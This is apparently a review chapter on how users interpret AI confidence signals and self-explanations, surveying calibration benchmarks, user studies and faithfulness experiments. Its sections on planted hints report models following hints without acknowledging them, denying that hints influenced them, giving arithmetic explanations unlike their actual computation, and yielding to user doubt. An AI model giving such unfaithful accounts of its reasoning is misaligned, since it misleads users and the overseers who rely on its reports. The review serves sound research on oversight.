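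Models differ a great deal in how well their stated confidence matches whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. The score was the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25 per cent would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models scored worse than the guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test.

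This score mixes accuracy with calibration, so a model can do well partly by getting the answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7 per cent of the time. A model with that accuracy that stated 83 per cent confidence for every answer would have scored about 0.143. Gemini's score was better than that, so its confidence figures carried information about particular answers.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on a narrower task, judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so the stated figure was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks,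 and underconfident on the easiest. Users are therefore most likely to see misleadingly high confidence on hard questions, where they most need a warning.

### What readers infer from an explanation

Most answers come without a confidence figure, so readers have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. The 301 participants were native English speakers in the United States, recruited through Prolific. Each saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice questions at levels from high school to professional exams, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers took each model's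 internal confidence from its token probabilities, which participants never saw.

In the first experiment, 122 participants read ordinary explanations. Internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far better than the readers did:

| Model | Type of question | AUC of internal confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
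| GPT-4o mini | Short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This may partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted roughly equal numbers at each level of model confidence, and the models answered only 50 to 63 per cent of the resulting set correctly. Readers who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have been too confident. The selection less easily explains why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since including many doubtful answers should make differences easier to notice.

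Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations hide a model's uncertainty. The people whose preferences guide post-training tend to like long, detailed explanations. And once the model has written an answer, it is most likely to continue with text that supports that answer.

In the second experiment, 179 other participants read answers in nine styles. The model first said that it was not sure, somewhat sure or sure, and then gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers were more confident in the answers when the model said it was more sure. Longer explanations also raised their confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 without an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

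The researchers then used the existing responses, rather than a new system, to examine what would happen if the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. They set two cut-off points, assigning "not sure" to low internal confidence and "sure" to high, and kept only the responses in which the participant had happened to see the assigned phrase. In these responses, participants' calibration and discrimination were both closer to the model's own.

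This result is almost automatic, because estimates that rise and fall with the phrases will track internal confidence whenever the phrases do. The simulation is still useful because it shows that readers can pick up a good signal. But every participant had actually used a system whose phrases were unrelated to its accuracy. People who used a well-matched system for weeks might learn to rely on its phrases more, or stop noticing them.

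Matching the phrases to the model's internal confidence improved participants' estimates but not their answers. Participants who saw multiple-choice questions chose an answer after reading the model's, and 82 per cent of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of those questions. They had only their own knowledge and the model's reply to go on, and the trivia participants were told not to look anything up. The experiment therefore measures how people read an answer rather than whether they check it.

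All three models are old, and nobody seems to have published a replication with newer ones. The closest study is the experiment by Warren and colleagues on sources and confidence signals, in which American chatbot users each rated one answer in June 2025. The wrong answers included watering a snake plant every day and calculating acceleration by multiplying force by mass. On a five-point scale of accuracy, right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, that difference corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55. This supports the finding that lay readers are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the researchers prepared the answers in advance, so the experiment does not show how well newer models express uncertainty.

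### "I'm not sure, but"

People can act on an expression of doubt when they are free to check the answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine and let them use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers, with links, attributed to "AI system A". The researchers had collected these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half were wrong. One group saw the answers unchanged. Two other groups saw half of the answers with an expression of doubt at the start, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but").

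| What participants saw | Participants' accuracy when the AI was right | Participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 88.5 per cent | 33.0 per cent |
| First-person doubt on half the answers | 90.2 per cent | 47.8 per cent |
| Impersonal doubt on half the answers | 88.7 per cent | 40.1 per cent |
| No AI answers | 77.9 per cent | 64.7 per cent |

First-person expressions of doubt raised overall accuracy from 63.9 to 72.8 per cent and lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9 to 74.8 per cent. Impersonal expressions had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Neither group clearly outperformed the participants without AI, who got 74.2 per cent right, but the comparison favours searching without AI because the AI was wrong half the time.

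The researchers placed the doubtful phrases at random, so the phrases didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They seem to have helped by prompting people to look further. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34 per cent of the answers that expressed doubt and 23 per cent of the others. The phrases also lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Impersonal doubt reduced participants' accuracy from 94.8 to 83.1 per cent when the AI was right and raised it from 32.8 to 48.0 per cent when it was wrong. Taken at face value, these figures imply that random impersonal doubt would do more harm than good if the AI were wrong less than about 43 per cent of the time. For first-person doubt, the break-even point is between a quarter and a third. An assistant that is usually right therefore needs to express doubt selectively, on the answers that are more likely to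 be wrong.

The study also shows that self-reports are a poor measure of checking. Participants said they had read the linked sources for 64 to 72 per cent of the questions, but they clicked on a link for only 31 to 35 per cent. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source. One wrote that if the title gave the same answer as the AI, "then I assumed it was the right answer".

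Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers 4 per cent of the time when they began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68 per cent with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88 per cent with "I'm sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, consistent with 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. The overall order is what one would expect from the ordinary meanings of the phrases. But *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) points out that people have long attached widely varying numbers to the same probability words, so two colleagues may interpret the same phrase differently.

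Microsoft now includes first-person expressions of doubt as an example in its design guidance, but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with actual users. Kim and colleagues did not test one of the phrases Microsoft suggests, "I am 60% confident that…".

### Scores, and scores that are wrong

People still have to decide how to act on a confidence figure, even though a number looks more exact than a phrase. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants made up their own rules. One became very sceptical below 50 per cent, another began to investigate below 45, and a third was comfortable with anything above 40. A fourth ignored the figure whenever they had no idea of the answer themselves, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

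*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of showing uncertainty to 192 Prolific participants, nearly all of them graduates and none in medical jobs. Everyone judged the same eight GPT-4o mini answers to medical questions, four of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty. A second saw a single score the model wrote for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning, with an adjusted score for each step. The fourth saw the words in darker or lighter red according to their token probabilities.

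None of the displays improved accuracy. The single score did not detectably change how often people agreed with the AI or how much they checked, though it made them less confident in their own answers. The red words raised agreement from 67 to 73 per cent, with increases on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because the unmarked words looked safe. The scores for each step reduced checking. Participants who saw them clicked on links for 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent in the group without scores, and searched the web less often. The paper also reports lower click rates for this group, 12 per cent for right answers and 20 per cent for wrong ones, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

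The step-by-step scores are worrying for oversight because people seem to have used the model's own figures in place of an outside check. But people who saw these scores did not agree with the AI more often, and they were about as accurate as everyone else, so the checks they skipped may not have helped much on these questions.

A confidence score can also be systematically too high or too low. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such scores in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, using an AI that recognised cities in photographs. The AI was not a language model, but the experiment isolates the effect of the score. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time in every group, while its average stated confidence was 60, 70 or 80 per cent depending on the group. Participants chose a city, saw the AI's suggestion and score, and then made a final choice.

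When the AI's confidence scores were too high, participants accepted wrong advice 41 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when the scores were accurate. When the scores were too low, participants rejected right advice 83 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent when they were accurate. The AI's help raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points with accurate scores, but by only 7.2 points with scores that were too high and 6.5 with scores that were too low. Only about a quarter of the participants in the two groups with misleading scores noticed the problem.

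That is hardly surprising, since nobody told them which answers were right. Even with feedback, they would take a long time to notice the bias. A system with 70 per cent accuracy gets about 14 of 20 answers right and one with 80 per cent accuracy gets about 16, but chance alone commonly changes the count by two. An office worker who learns of errors only when a manager complains is very unlikely to detect such a bias.

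In a second experiment with 126 new participants, the researchers disclosed whether the scores were too high or too low and gave feedback after each practice task. About three-quarters now recognised the problem, but knowing that a score was unreliable did not tell them which answers to doubt. Participants accepted less wrong advice from the overconfident AI but rejected more of its right advice, and overall they did no better.

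### What people think a percentage means

Few studies have asked people directly what they take a confidence figure to be. Warren and colleagues did so in interviews with eight American users aged 16 to 29, in March 2025. The interviewees looked at designs for a chatbot that labelled its medical answers with "high" or "low" confidence or with a percentage. Their explanations of a percentage fell into four groups:

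- the chance that the answer is right
- the share of the answer that is accurate
- how closely the answer follows its source
- a sign that the system has already checked the answer

Several people moved from one meaning to another during the interview. The differences matter when the office worker decides what to check. Suppose "85 per cent" appears beside the list of five references. If it is the chance that each reference is sound, and the references are independent, the chance that all five are sound is 0.85⁵, or about 44 per cent, so at least one is probably bad. If it describes how closely the text follows its sources, it doesn't measure whether those sources are any good. If it means the system has already checked, the worker has nothing left to do. One interviewee reasoned this way about an answer with high confidence: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

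Others used the confidence figure more cautiously. One thought it could help determine "how much research I should put in myself", and participants often wanted sources alongside it to see what it was based on. Eight young people are too few to show how common each interpretation is. In the same researchers' survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer, so many people may never have thought about what such a rating means.

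Kim and colleagues asked the 186 participants who had seen phrases expressing uncertainty when and why they thought the system used them. A majority (102) thought the system had been unable to answer the question, for instance because it had found nothing or had found conflicting sources. Three thought it calculated a certainty score and added the phrase when the score was low. A few suspected that the company wanted to avoid liability or make the system seem human. The researchers had actually inserted the phrases at random, which participants could not have known. The majority's theory was wrong, but it gave people a good reason to look elsewhere for an answer.

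Some participants in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues admitted that they did not know where the scores came from. One wrote, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined". Others noticed that the scores did not always match the quality of the answers and, with good reason, became less willing to rely on them.

### Misunderstanding or a poor signal

Most of the experimental results suggest that failures of confidence signals are better explained by poor signals than by people misunderstanding them. Readers become more confident when the wording expresses more confidence, and their decisions improve with accurate scores and worsen with inaccurate ones. If a stated confidence figure has an AUC of 0.6, even someone who understands it perfectly and uses it to choose between a right and a wrong answer will choose correctly only 60 per cent of the time.

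Some of the evidence does point to misunderstanding. Believing that a high confidence figure means someone or something has already checked the answer would be a mistake even if the figure were accurate. Readers also treat length as a sign of accuracy, although it did not help them in the experiments. They also miss reasonable inferences. If a system declines to answer when it is unsure, its definite answers should be more reliable, but participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) did not see a system's definite answers as more confident when it sometimes refused to answer.

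Some people may also pay little attention to the signal. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, some designs showed confidence as 85 or 30 per cent, and others used words or labels to express high or low confidence. Across all the designs, high confidence raised perceived accuracy only from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. A person who took 30 per cent to be the chance that an answer was right should have rated it far lower. However, the participants were judging an answer to someone else's question in a screenshot and had no reason to act on it.

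*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high. Explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they felt they relied on the AI. This counts against misunderstanding as the main problem, since an explanation should then have helped. However, explaining why an AI is uncertain about a particular case is different from explaining what the certainty figure measures.

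None of these experiments gave people the same confidence figure but different beliefs about where it came from. Researchers could show everyone "85 per cent" and tell one group that software had calculated it from ten separate answers, and the other that the model had written it when asked. If the folk theory that confidence is a measurement matters for oversight, the first group should check less. As with links, the test would need wrong answers that participants could easily check. Otherwise, as Steyvers and colleagues found, people can become better at recognising doubtful answers and still have no better answer to give.

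## Experiments on a model's explanations of itself

The quickest response to a doubtful answer is to ask the assistant about it. People ask why it gave the answer, whether it is sure, or whether it made something up. Some products also show a reasoning trace before anyone asks. These replies and traces are self-explanations, a model's own accounts of how or why it produced an output.

When a model explains an earlier answer, it works from the conversation so far, which includes that answer but usually no record of the computation behind it. Processing the same words again recreates many of the same internal states. The model could in principle use those states in its explanation, and experiments can test how often it does.

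### An argument or a report

Suppose the report on staff turnover gives a rate of 20 per cent and the office worker asks where the figure came from. The assistant replies that 24 people left a company of 120, and that 24 / 120 is 20 per cent. The worker can treat this as an argument and check each step by looking up the number of leavers and doing the division. With the steps written out, someone from human resources might also notice a mistake that they couldn't have found from the 20 per cent figure alone. The assistant divided by the headcount at the start of the year, but the company grew from 120 to 200 people over the year, and the usual method divides by the average headcount, here 160, which gives 15 per cent.

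The worker can also treat the reply as a report of what caused the answer. The reply is then true only if the model divided 24 by 120 when it first wrote "20 per cent", rather than, for example, writing a figure typical of such reports. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes the actual cause. The worker can't check whether this explanation is faithful, but that hardly matters for the turnover rate, because dividing by 120 is the wrong method however the model arrived at its figure.

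Faithfulness matters more when the worker relies on something outside the argument, such as which evidence the assistant used. Suppose the assistant writes that it considered all 40 exit interviews before concluding that people left over pay. Five well-chosen quotations can make that conclusion convincing even if the other 35 interviews had no influence on it.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers can test faithfulness by comparing a model's account of how it reached an answer with measurements of its internal activity. Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and the sum 36 + 59. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable ideas, and traced how some features activated others as the model computed the answer.

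They found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using what amounted to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives one ending in 5. Together the two paths produced 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method does give the right answer, but it isn't the one Claude used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without them. It therefore learned two separate skills, and nothing in its training ensured that its explanations matched its calculations.

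In the same research, the model's explanation was faithful when a problem required the square root of 0.64. It wrote out the step, and the researchers could see the corresponding computation inside it. But when a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, and the researchers found no trace of one. When the prompt also suggested an answer, the model worked backwards from it to find intermediate steps that led there. These steps are especially misleading because they look like independent support for the user's own guess.

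These examples show that unfaithful explanations occur, but not how often. Anthropic's tools capture only part of the computation, even for short prompts, so the model might have calculated the cosine in a part they did not capture.

### Planting a hint

A second kind of test needs no access to the inside of the model. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges it:

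faithfulness rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint / all switched answers

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied this test to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the wrong answer the hint suggested, and it acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and larger models were not reliably more faithful.

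The models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged the hint 79.4 per cent of the time when the prompt stated that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9 per cent when it gave a Stanford professor's opinion, and only 35.5 per cent when it claimed that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. Opinions and earlier answers are much more common in office work than stolen answer keys. A worker who writes "my manager thinks people are leaving because of pay" has given the model a hint, and its explanation may not mention the manager.

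These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher grades the reasoning. Young mainly used another language model to grade whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure first searched for telltale words and counted them as acknowledgement. For the professor's opinion, the second procedure gave an acknowledgement rate of 97.3 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent from the main grader. The most likely explanation is that the models almost always mentioned the professor, but often presented the answer as if they had reached it for other reasons.

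Young also cites a 2025 evaluation by Chen and colleagues, who found faithfulness rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young found a rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, but used more explicit hints and broader grading, and the company serving the model may have updated it. The difference between the studies therefore doesn't show that reasoning models have become more faithful.

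For users, the gap between the reasoning trace and the final answer may matter more. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its traces and none of its answers. Young interprets this as suppression, though a final answer is also much shorter than a trace and has to omit most of it. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of the trace instead of the trace itself.

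### What happens when someone asks about the hint

A worker who suspects that something influenced a model's answer can ask the model about it directly. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in December 2025 on prompts that contained a hint. With ordinary instructions to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7 per cent of trials. That figure includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and there was little reason to mention it, so it is not a faithfulness rate. Mehta then asked whether the model had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced its reasoning. The model replied that it had noticed the hint in 99.4 per cent of the trials.

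Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. But the hints were still in the conversation when the models were questioned, so they could have first noticed them then. Mehta acknowledges that the question may have prompted the answer.

A less conspicuous figure in the same paper matters more for oversight. In 382 trials, a model followed the hint to a wrong answer without mentioning it. The paper lists 317 of these, or 83 per cent, as cases in which the model "denied" it in the follow-up. Most of these can't have been denials of having seen the hint, because models denied that in only about 33 of all the relevant trials. Presumably the models said that they had seen the hint but that it had not influenced them. If so, when asked, they usually told the truth about what was in the prompt but gave a false account of what had caused their answer.

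Asking models in advance to report hints can lead them to report hints that aren't there. Mehta gave some models questions without hints, but told them to look for hints before answering and to report any they found. The models reported a hint in 150 of 220 trials (68.2 per cent). A worker who asks an assistant to list everything that might have biased its answer may therefore get a list even if nothing did.

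Models have some limited access to their own states. Young cites research showing that models can partly predict whether they will answer a question correctly, and the confidence experiments found useful information about accuracy inside models. Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude, where a group of features leads it by default to reply that it doesn't have enough information. When the subject is familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress that default and Claude answers. The researchers confirmed this by activating the features for a known answer, which made Claude reply that Michael Batkin, a person unfamiliar to it, played chess.

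This internal signal tracks familiarity, which is only loosely related to truth. Anthropic found that it can misfire when Claude recognises a name but knows little else about the person. An invented article attributed to a famous researcher seems likely to cause this kind of error. A model also can't necessarily describe, when asked, a signal that affects what it does. For example, Claude didn't describe either of the two paths it used for addition.

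### When explanations help people find errors

Even an unfaithful explanation could be worth showing if it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the oldest relevant experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people recruited through Prolific judged whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. Each participant judged 20 claims with one of five kinds of help, which left only 16 people in each group. GPT-3.5, given passages from Wikipedia, wrote the explanations and judged 78 per cent of the claims correctly.

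| What participants saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61 per cent | 49 per cent |
| Wikipedia passages | 79 per cent | 54 per cent |
| An explanation with a verdict | 87 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Arguments for and against the claim | 73 per cent | 56 per cent |
| Passages and an explanation | 87 per cent | 43 per cent |

Overall, participants were 74 per cent accurate with explanations and 73 per cent accurate with passages, against 59 per cent without help. Reading an explanation took about one minute per claim, and reading the passages took about two and a half. But participants given a wrong explanation were less accurate than those with no help. Adding the passages to the explanation did not clearly improve accuracy, even though participants spent as long on each claim as those who had only the passages.

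Some participants did judge the explanation as an argument. When they correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (about 41 per cent of cases) was that it contradicted itself. One explanation called a claim about a man's death and burial false, then gave details that confirmed it. People who knew nothing about the subject could catch such errors, but they had no way to tell when a consistent explanation rested on a false fact.

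Showing people arguments on both sides reduced their overreliance on GPT-3.5, but also made them less accurate when the model was right. On these figures, showing both sides would improve accuracy overall only if the model were wrong more than about 40 per cent of the time. Error rates that high are rare in the ordinary tasks people use current models for, though perhaps not in the hardest ones.

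Palod and colleagues compared more kinds of explanation in 2026. They recruited high school graduates through Prolific and divided them into five groups of 25. The participants saw physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and most of them could not solve problems this hard. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

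| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 per cent | 54.2 per cent | 47.3 per cent |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0 per cent | 54.0 per cent | 41.9 per cent |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0 per cent | 51.0 per cent | 43.6 per cent |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0 per cent | 58.0 per cent | 43.9 per cent |
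| Arguments for and against | 67.7 per cent | 46.9 per cent | 40.9 per cent |

The last column shows what Palod and colleagues call false trust, which was highest among people who saw no explanation. The results don't support the claims in their abstract that traces and one-sided explanations made people accept more answers whether or not they were right, and that only arguments for and against helped people tell the difference. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People who saw it judged 60.4 per cent of answers correctly, the same as those who saw both sides. The argument that the answer was right raised acceptance of wrong answers by less than four points, which could easily be chance with groups this small.

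The advantage of showing both sides also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Showing both sides made people more sceptical than showing the trace did, by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. The two methods therefore performed equally well when half the answers were wrong, but the trace would have done better with a more accurate model.

Participants also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said it had for 83.0 per cent of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5 per cent of the traces. Yet a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, so they could not have been reports of how R1 reached its answers. People apparently judged whether an explanation showed how the AI reached its answer by how clearly it argued for that answer.

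According to Palod and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them judge accuracy. Explanations carry information, but people also respond to how convincing they are, and the relative influence of the two varies between experiments.

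### Errors that readers see and errors they miss

Some kinds of error are much easier to find in written reasoning than others. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 Mechanical Turk workers a moral judgement about a picture with a short description, along with a model's reasoning. The researchers had planted an error in most of the chains of reasoning, and they asked the workers whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical mistake. The workers reported one in 69.0 per cent of the chains with a contradiction and 66.3 per cent of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4 per cent of those that left out an important step. They also reported a mistake in 15.5 per cent of the chains that had none.

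Readers could find the invented details because they had the picture and description in front of them. Office workers usually lack the source documents they would need to do the same. Omissions are harder to find because nothing on the page looks wrong. Park and colleagues found that omissions were also the most common error in the reasoning that models produced without interference. An unmentioned hint is an omission too, so a reader who is good at finding contradictions may still miss it.

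Words such as "definitely" and "clearly" lowered the odds that a participant reported an error by about 39 per cent, compared with a neutral tone, but hardly changed how much people trusted the model. Trust was strongly correlated with agreement with the verdict (0.82). On moral questions, where readers have their own opinions, many seem to have accepted the reasoning because they agreed with the conclusion.

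Showing reasoning still has clear advantages. The worker in the turnover example could find the wrong headcount only because the assistant had written it down. Young cites research in which feedback on every step of a mathematical solution trained models better than feedback on the final answer alone, so written steps can show where a solution goes wrong. An expert who knows which step usually fails can go straight to it. Experiments have hardly tested this advantage, because most recruit people who don't know the subject. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants who said they knew the answer to a problem did no better with a trace than without one, but these cases were too few to support a conclusion.

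The format of a model's reasoning also affects how well people find errors in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people to evaluate GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, some of it with a single planted error. People preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in a plain sequence of steps. The formats they preferred led to more false alarms about correct reasoning, and to high trust with little willingness to verify. A company that chooses a format by asking users which they like may therefore choose one that is worse for oversight.

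Traces may also be useful for oversight even if ordinary users don't read them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that reasoning in human language lets overseers look for signs that a system intends to misbehave. A trace can serve this purpose without being complete if it reveals enough of the serious problems, and Young's models did acknowledge the stolen answer key more often than they acknowledged the professor.

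### Which steps caused which

People may be able to check the steps of a trace and still misunderstand how the model used them. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3 had written for 15 school mathematics problems. They treated each sentence as a step. To test whether an earlier step had influenced a later one, they deleted only the earlier sentence and had the model write the later one again. If its meaning changed, the deleted step had influenced it. The model always chose its most likely token, so chance could not explain the change.

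The researchers then recruited 80 people with university degrees through Prolific and gave each 50 questions. In each question, participants saw a target sentence and four earlier sentences, and had to pick the earlier sentence whose removal would change the target. They also saw how the changed sentence would begin. On average they chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Nobody got more than 48 per cent right, and neither a technical education nor familiarity with reasoning traces made a detectable difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the popular answer was right only about 40 per cent of the time.

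One question helps explain the low scores. The problem was about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four options restated the problem, including the length of a sprint, and looks like the obvious choice. The right answer was the model's statement that it would break the problem down step by step. Deleting that statement changed what the model wrote next, while deleting the restatement made little difference, presumably because the model could still read the length in the original problem.

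The obvious choice would be a sensible answer if the question were where the fact came from in the argument. The experiment shows that even educated readers with plenty of time can't recover the causes of a model's output by reading its trace as they would a person's account of their thinking. It doesn't show that traces are useless for finding mistakes, since participants could probably have checked easily that three sprints of 60 metres make 180. Accuracy also varied by model, from 20.9 per cent for Qwen-3 to 37.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, so some traces may be less misleading than others.

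### Asking the same model to check its answer

A model can find real mistakes in its own work when someone asks it to look again, but the user may find it hard to tell when it has. The question "Are you sure?" becomes part of the conversation and suggests that the user has doubts. Young cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which five leading assistants consistently shifted towards answers that the user had suggested. An assistant that changes its answer may therefore have found an error or merely responded to the doubt. It may keep its answer because the answer is right, but its earlier reply is also part of the conversation and can influence the next one. Young's models sometimes switched to a wrong option just because the prompt stated that they had chosen it before.

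The reply is useful when it contains something the worker can check. The worker learns almost nothing from "yes, 20 per cent is correct". But if the assistant writes that it divided by the January headcount and should have used the yearly average, the worker can confirm the correction with a calculator and the staff records. This check works whether the model noticed the mistake by itself or was only responding to the doubt.

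A worker can avoid some of the pressure by asking the question again in a new conversation without revealing any suspicion. Incompatible answers prove that at least one is wrong, but matching answers are much weaker evidence of accuracy because the model may simply repeat its mistake. The worker also cannot rely on a model to notice what an explanation leaves out. When Park and colleagues gave models the same error-finding task as their human participants, the models caught most contradictions and invented details but were much less reliable at catching omissions.

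A worker who asks a model "did you make this up?" has to check the answer outside the conversation. A name may be familiar to the model, but whether an article exists depends on what someone published. Models judged references poorly in the *GhostCite* experiment, and ChatGPT falsely reassured a lawyer who asked whether a case was real. Asking for a page number or an exact quotation is more useful, as long as the worker then looks for it in the source. The model may invent the quotation too, but searching the article will show that it isn't there.

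## How workers use and check models in practice

In most of the experiments, people judged answers to questions that someone else had chosen, and a wrong judgement had few consequences for them. At work, people choose what to ask, have other things to do, and may have to defend the result to a manager or client. Some researchers have followed workers through months of ordinary use, and others have analysed records of what people clicked and typed.

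### Office software and hospital scans

Researchers studied workers' ideas about new technology long before chatbots existed. Orlikowski and Gash (1993) gave the name "technological frames" to the assumptions, expectations and knowledge that people in an organisation use to understand a technology. Their example was a large consulting firm that introduced Lotus Notes, a program for sharing messages and databases, in 1991. The firm's technology managers expected it to transform the business. Many consultants knew little about it and thought of it in terms of programs they already had, as "big email" or perhaps a new version of their spreadsheet. They then used it largely for email.

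People also had reasons to avoid Notes that did not depend on how well they understood it. One manager had worked 600 hours of overtime and had no time to worry about the program. Another feared posting something wrong in a shared database and having somebody catch it.

The closest precedent for checking a model's output comes from radiologists. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed three departments of a large American hospital where doctors used image-recognition tools rather than language models. In the lung and breast cancer departments, doctors made their own judgement before seeing what the tool had marked. Its markings usually differed from their judgement and never came with an explanation.

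When the lung specialists disagreed with the model, they enlarged the area, compared it with older scans and often changed their diagnosis. One of them examined three marks he had not expected, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. The breast specialists usually glanced at the marked area and dismissed the mark.

Neither group knew why the tools marked what they did, so the difference can't be explained by one group understanding its tool better. Time explains some of the difference, since each breast specialist evaluated over 100 patients a day, and one more minute per patient would have added more than an hour and a half. But the lung specialists were overworked too. They made time because their tool occasionally found something they had missed, while the breast specialists had spent years looking at marks they considered harmless. The researchers did not have patients'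 later health records, so they could not say whether the breast specialists were wrong to ignore the tool.

### Seven months of configuration work

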